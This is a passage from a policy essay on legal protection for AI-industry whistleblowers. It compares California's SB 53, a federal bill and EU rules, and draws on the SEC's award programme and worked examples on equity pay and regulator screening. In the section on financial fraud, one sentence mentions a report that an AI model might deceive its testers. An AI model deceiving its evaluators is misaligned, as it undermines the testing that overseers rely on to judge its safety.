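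The federal bill would cover independent contractors but probably not the staff of outside evaluation groups, who work for their own organisation. Neither SB 53 nor the bill clearly protects METR's six evaluators at Anthropic if they report the company to the government.

An earlier American law shows how a narrow definition of who is covered can leave whistleblowers unprotected. After the accounting scandals of the early 2000s, Congress protected employees of publicly traded companies who report fraud. According to Gitau and colleagues, two senators later complained that the Department of Labor had dismissed more than 1,000 of the first 1,600 cases, many because the employee worked for a private subsidiary. Congress then amended the law to include subsidiaries, and the Supreme Court ruled in 2014 that it also covered contractors' employees.

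### Pay, visas and ordinary duties

Court remedies suit employees who depend on a salary, but much of an AI researcher's pay is equity. Suppose Ruth earns a salary of $300,000, has equity that vests at $250,000 a month, and wins her case after two years. Under the federal bill, double back pay on her salary would be $1.2 million. If the court also doubled the $6 million of equity that would have vested in that time, she would receive $13.2 million. Gitau and colleagues report that the case law on unvested equity is thin and contested. Congress could settle the question by including equity in the definition of back pay.

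Many researchers also depend on employer-sponsored visas, so dismissal may force them to leave the country long before a court rules. Gitau and colleagues propose letting them stay and work for up to two years at a time while their complaint is pending. An order keeping them in their jobs during the case would also help. SB 53 allows such orders, but the federal bill does not provide for them.

Safety researchers report dangers as part of their ordinary work, so some employers might argue that a routine test report is not whistleblowing. *AI Whistleblowing Law* (Ganz and Koch, 2026) recommends that statutes explicitly protect such reports. SB 53 leaves less room for the employers' argument than most laws do, because it covers only employees whose job is to deal with these risks. A researcher should still state in writing that she is reporting a danger or a violation, so that the company can't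 later claim she was only filing test results.

Gitau and colleagues also propose that courts presume retaliation when a company acts against an employee within 90 days of a report. California already applies a similar presumption to some employment claims. The proposed rule would cover immediate retaliation, but a manager could avoid it by waiting until the 90 days had passed.

### Secrets, false reports and regulators

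AI companies can reasonably worry that broad whistleblower laws would expose their trade secrets. LawAI, which supports such laws, warns that if the law protected every disclosure about an advanced model, a company could obtain a rival's secrets by hiring the rival's staff. A public report about a dangerous ability might also show others how to reproduce it. These are good reasons to send confidential evidence to a public authority first.

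SB 53 deals with the problem by limiting whom employees may tell. It also exempts their reports from California's public records law and requires officials to consider trade secrets and security before passing a report on. But it leaves employees with no protected way to warn the public if the Attorney General does nothing. The Directive's rules for going public are a better compromise, especially if an employee can describe the danger without publishing the method.

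A law that protected only employees who turned out to be right would protect very few, because most people can't be certain before an investigation. The requirement for reasonable belief screens out pure guesses, and the European Union requires its member states to penalise people who knowingly report false information. The American laws also cover only specific dangers, so Jacob Coxon's general warning that the AI race could end in catastrophe would probably not qualify.

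The more serious objection is that regulators may not be able to judge the reports they receive. Suppose an office gets 100 reports, of which five describe a real danger. If its staff assess each report correctly 70 per cent of the time, they will investigate about 32, and only three or four of those will involve a real danger. If experts assess them correctly 95 per cent of the time, they will investigate nine or ten, and about half will involve a real danger. Without technical staff, the office would spend most of its investigations on false alarms and miss more of the real dangers.

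LawAI found that California's Attorney General has no clear mandate to intervene when a company has broken no law, and that no federal authority has established jurisdiction over catastrophic AI risks. An employee could therefore make a protected report of a danger that breaks no law to an official who, however expert, could only tell other officials.

### What the SEC's awards show

The SEC, the American financial regulator, runs the best-known whistleblower programme. Between 2012 and mid-2025 it awarded more than $2.2 billion to more than 444 people, according to Bullock and Arnold. The average award was about $5 million, though a few very large awards probably account for much of the total. Koivula and Koch credit the programme with enabling more than $6.3 billion in financial penalties. Although the SEC already supervised the industry closely, insiders evidently had information that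 it valued.

The SEC's record only partly supports AI whistleblower laws, because its programme pays whistleblowers as well as protecting them, and none of the three AI laws offers a reward. The SEC normally pays between 10 and 30 per cent of the money it collects. At those rates, the maximum penalty of $1 million for a violation of SB 53 would earn an employee at most $300,000, little more than the value of Ruth's equity that vests in a month. An employee who reported a danger that broke no law would receive nothing, because there would be no penalty to share.

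Financial fraud is also easier to recognise. Investigators can compare a company's accounts with its bank records, and the SEC employs people who know how to do this. A report that a model might deceive its testers is much harder for an official to assess.

Ganz and Koch write that whistleblower protections uncover 40 per cent of fraud in other industries, compared with 16.5 per cent for internal audits. Figures like these show that insiders' reports are valuable, but not how many insiders would have stayed silent without legal protection. The laws may also change how companies behave before anyone reports them, an effect that counting reports cannot measure.

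The SEC's approach to contracts that discourage reporting would carry over easily to AI companies. Its Rule 21F-17 forbids companies to impede reports to the SEC, and the agency has often used it against contracts that might discourage employees from reporting, even without proof that anyone stayed silent. The federal AI bill would make such a contract unenforceable against someone who reports, but Gitau and colleagues want the bill to ban these contracts. They are right, because an employee who believes a contract binds her will probably never test it in court.

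SB 53 and Article 87 are both too new for their effects to be clear. From 1 January 2027, California's Attorney General must publish anonymised information each year about the reports covered employees have made. EU governments already have to send the Commission whatever national statistics they have on reports and the resulting investigations. Neither requirement covers how many employees claimed retaliation or how many of those claims succeeded, which a researcher deciding whether to come forward would most want to know.
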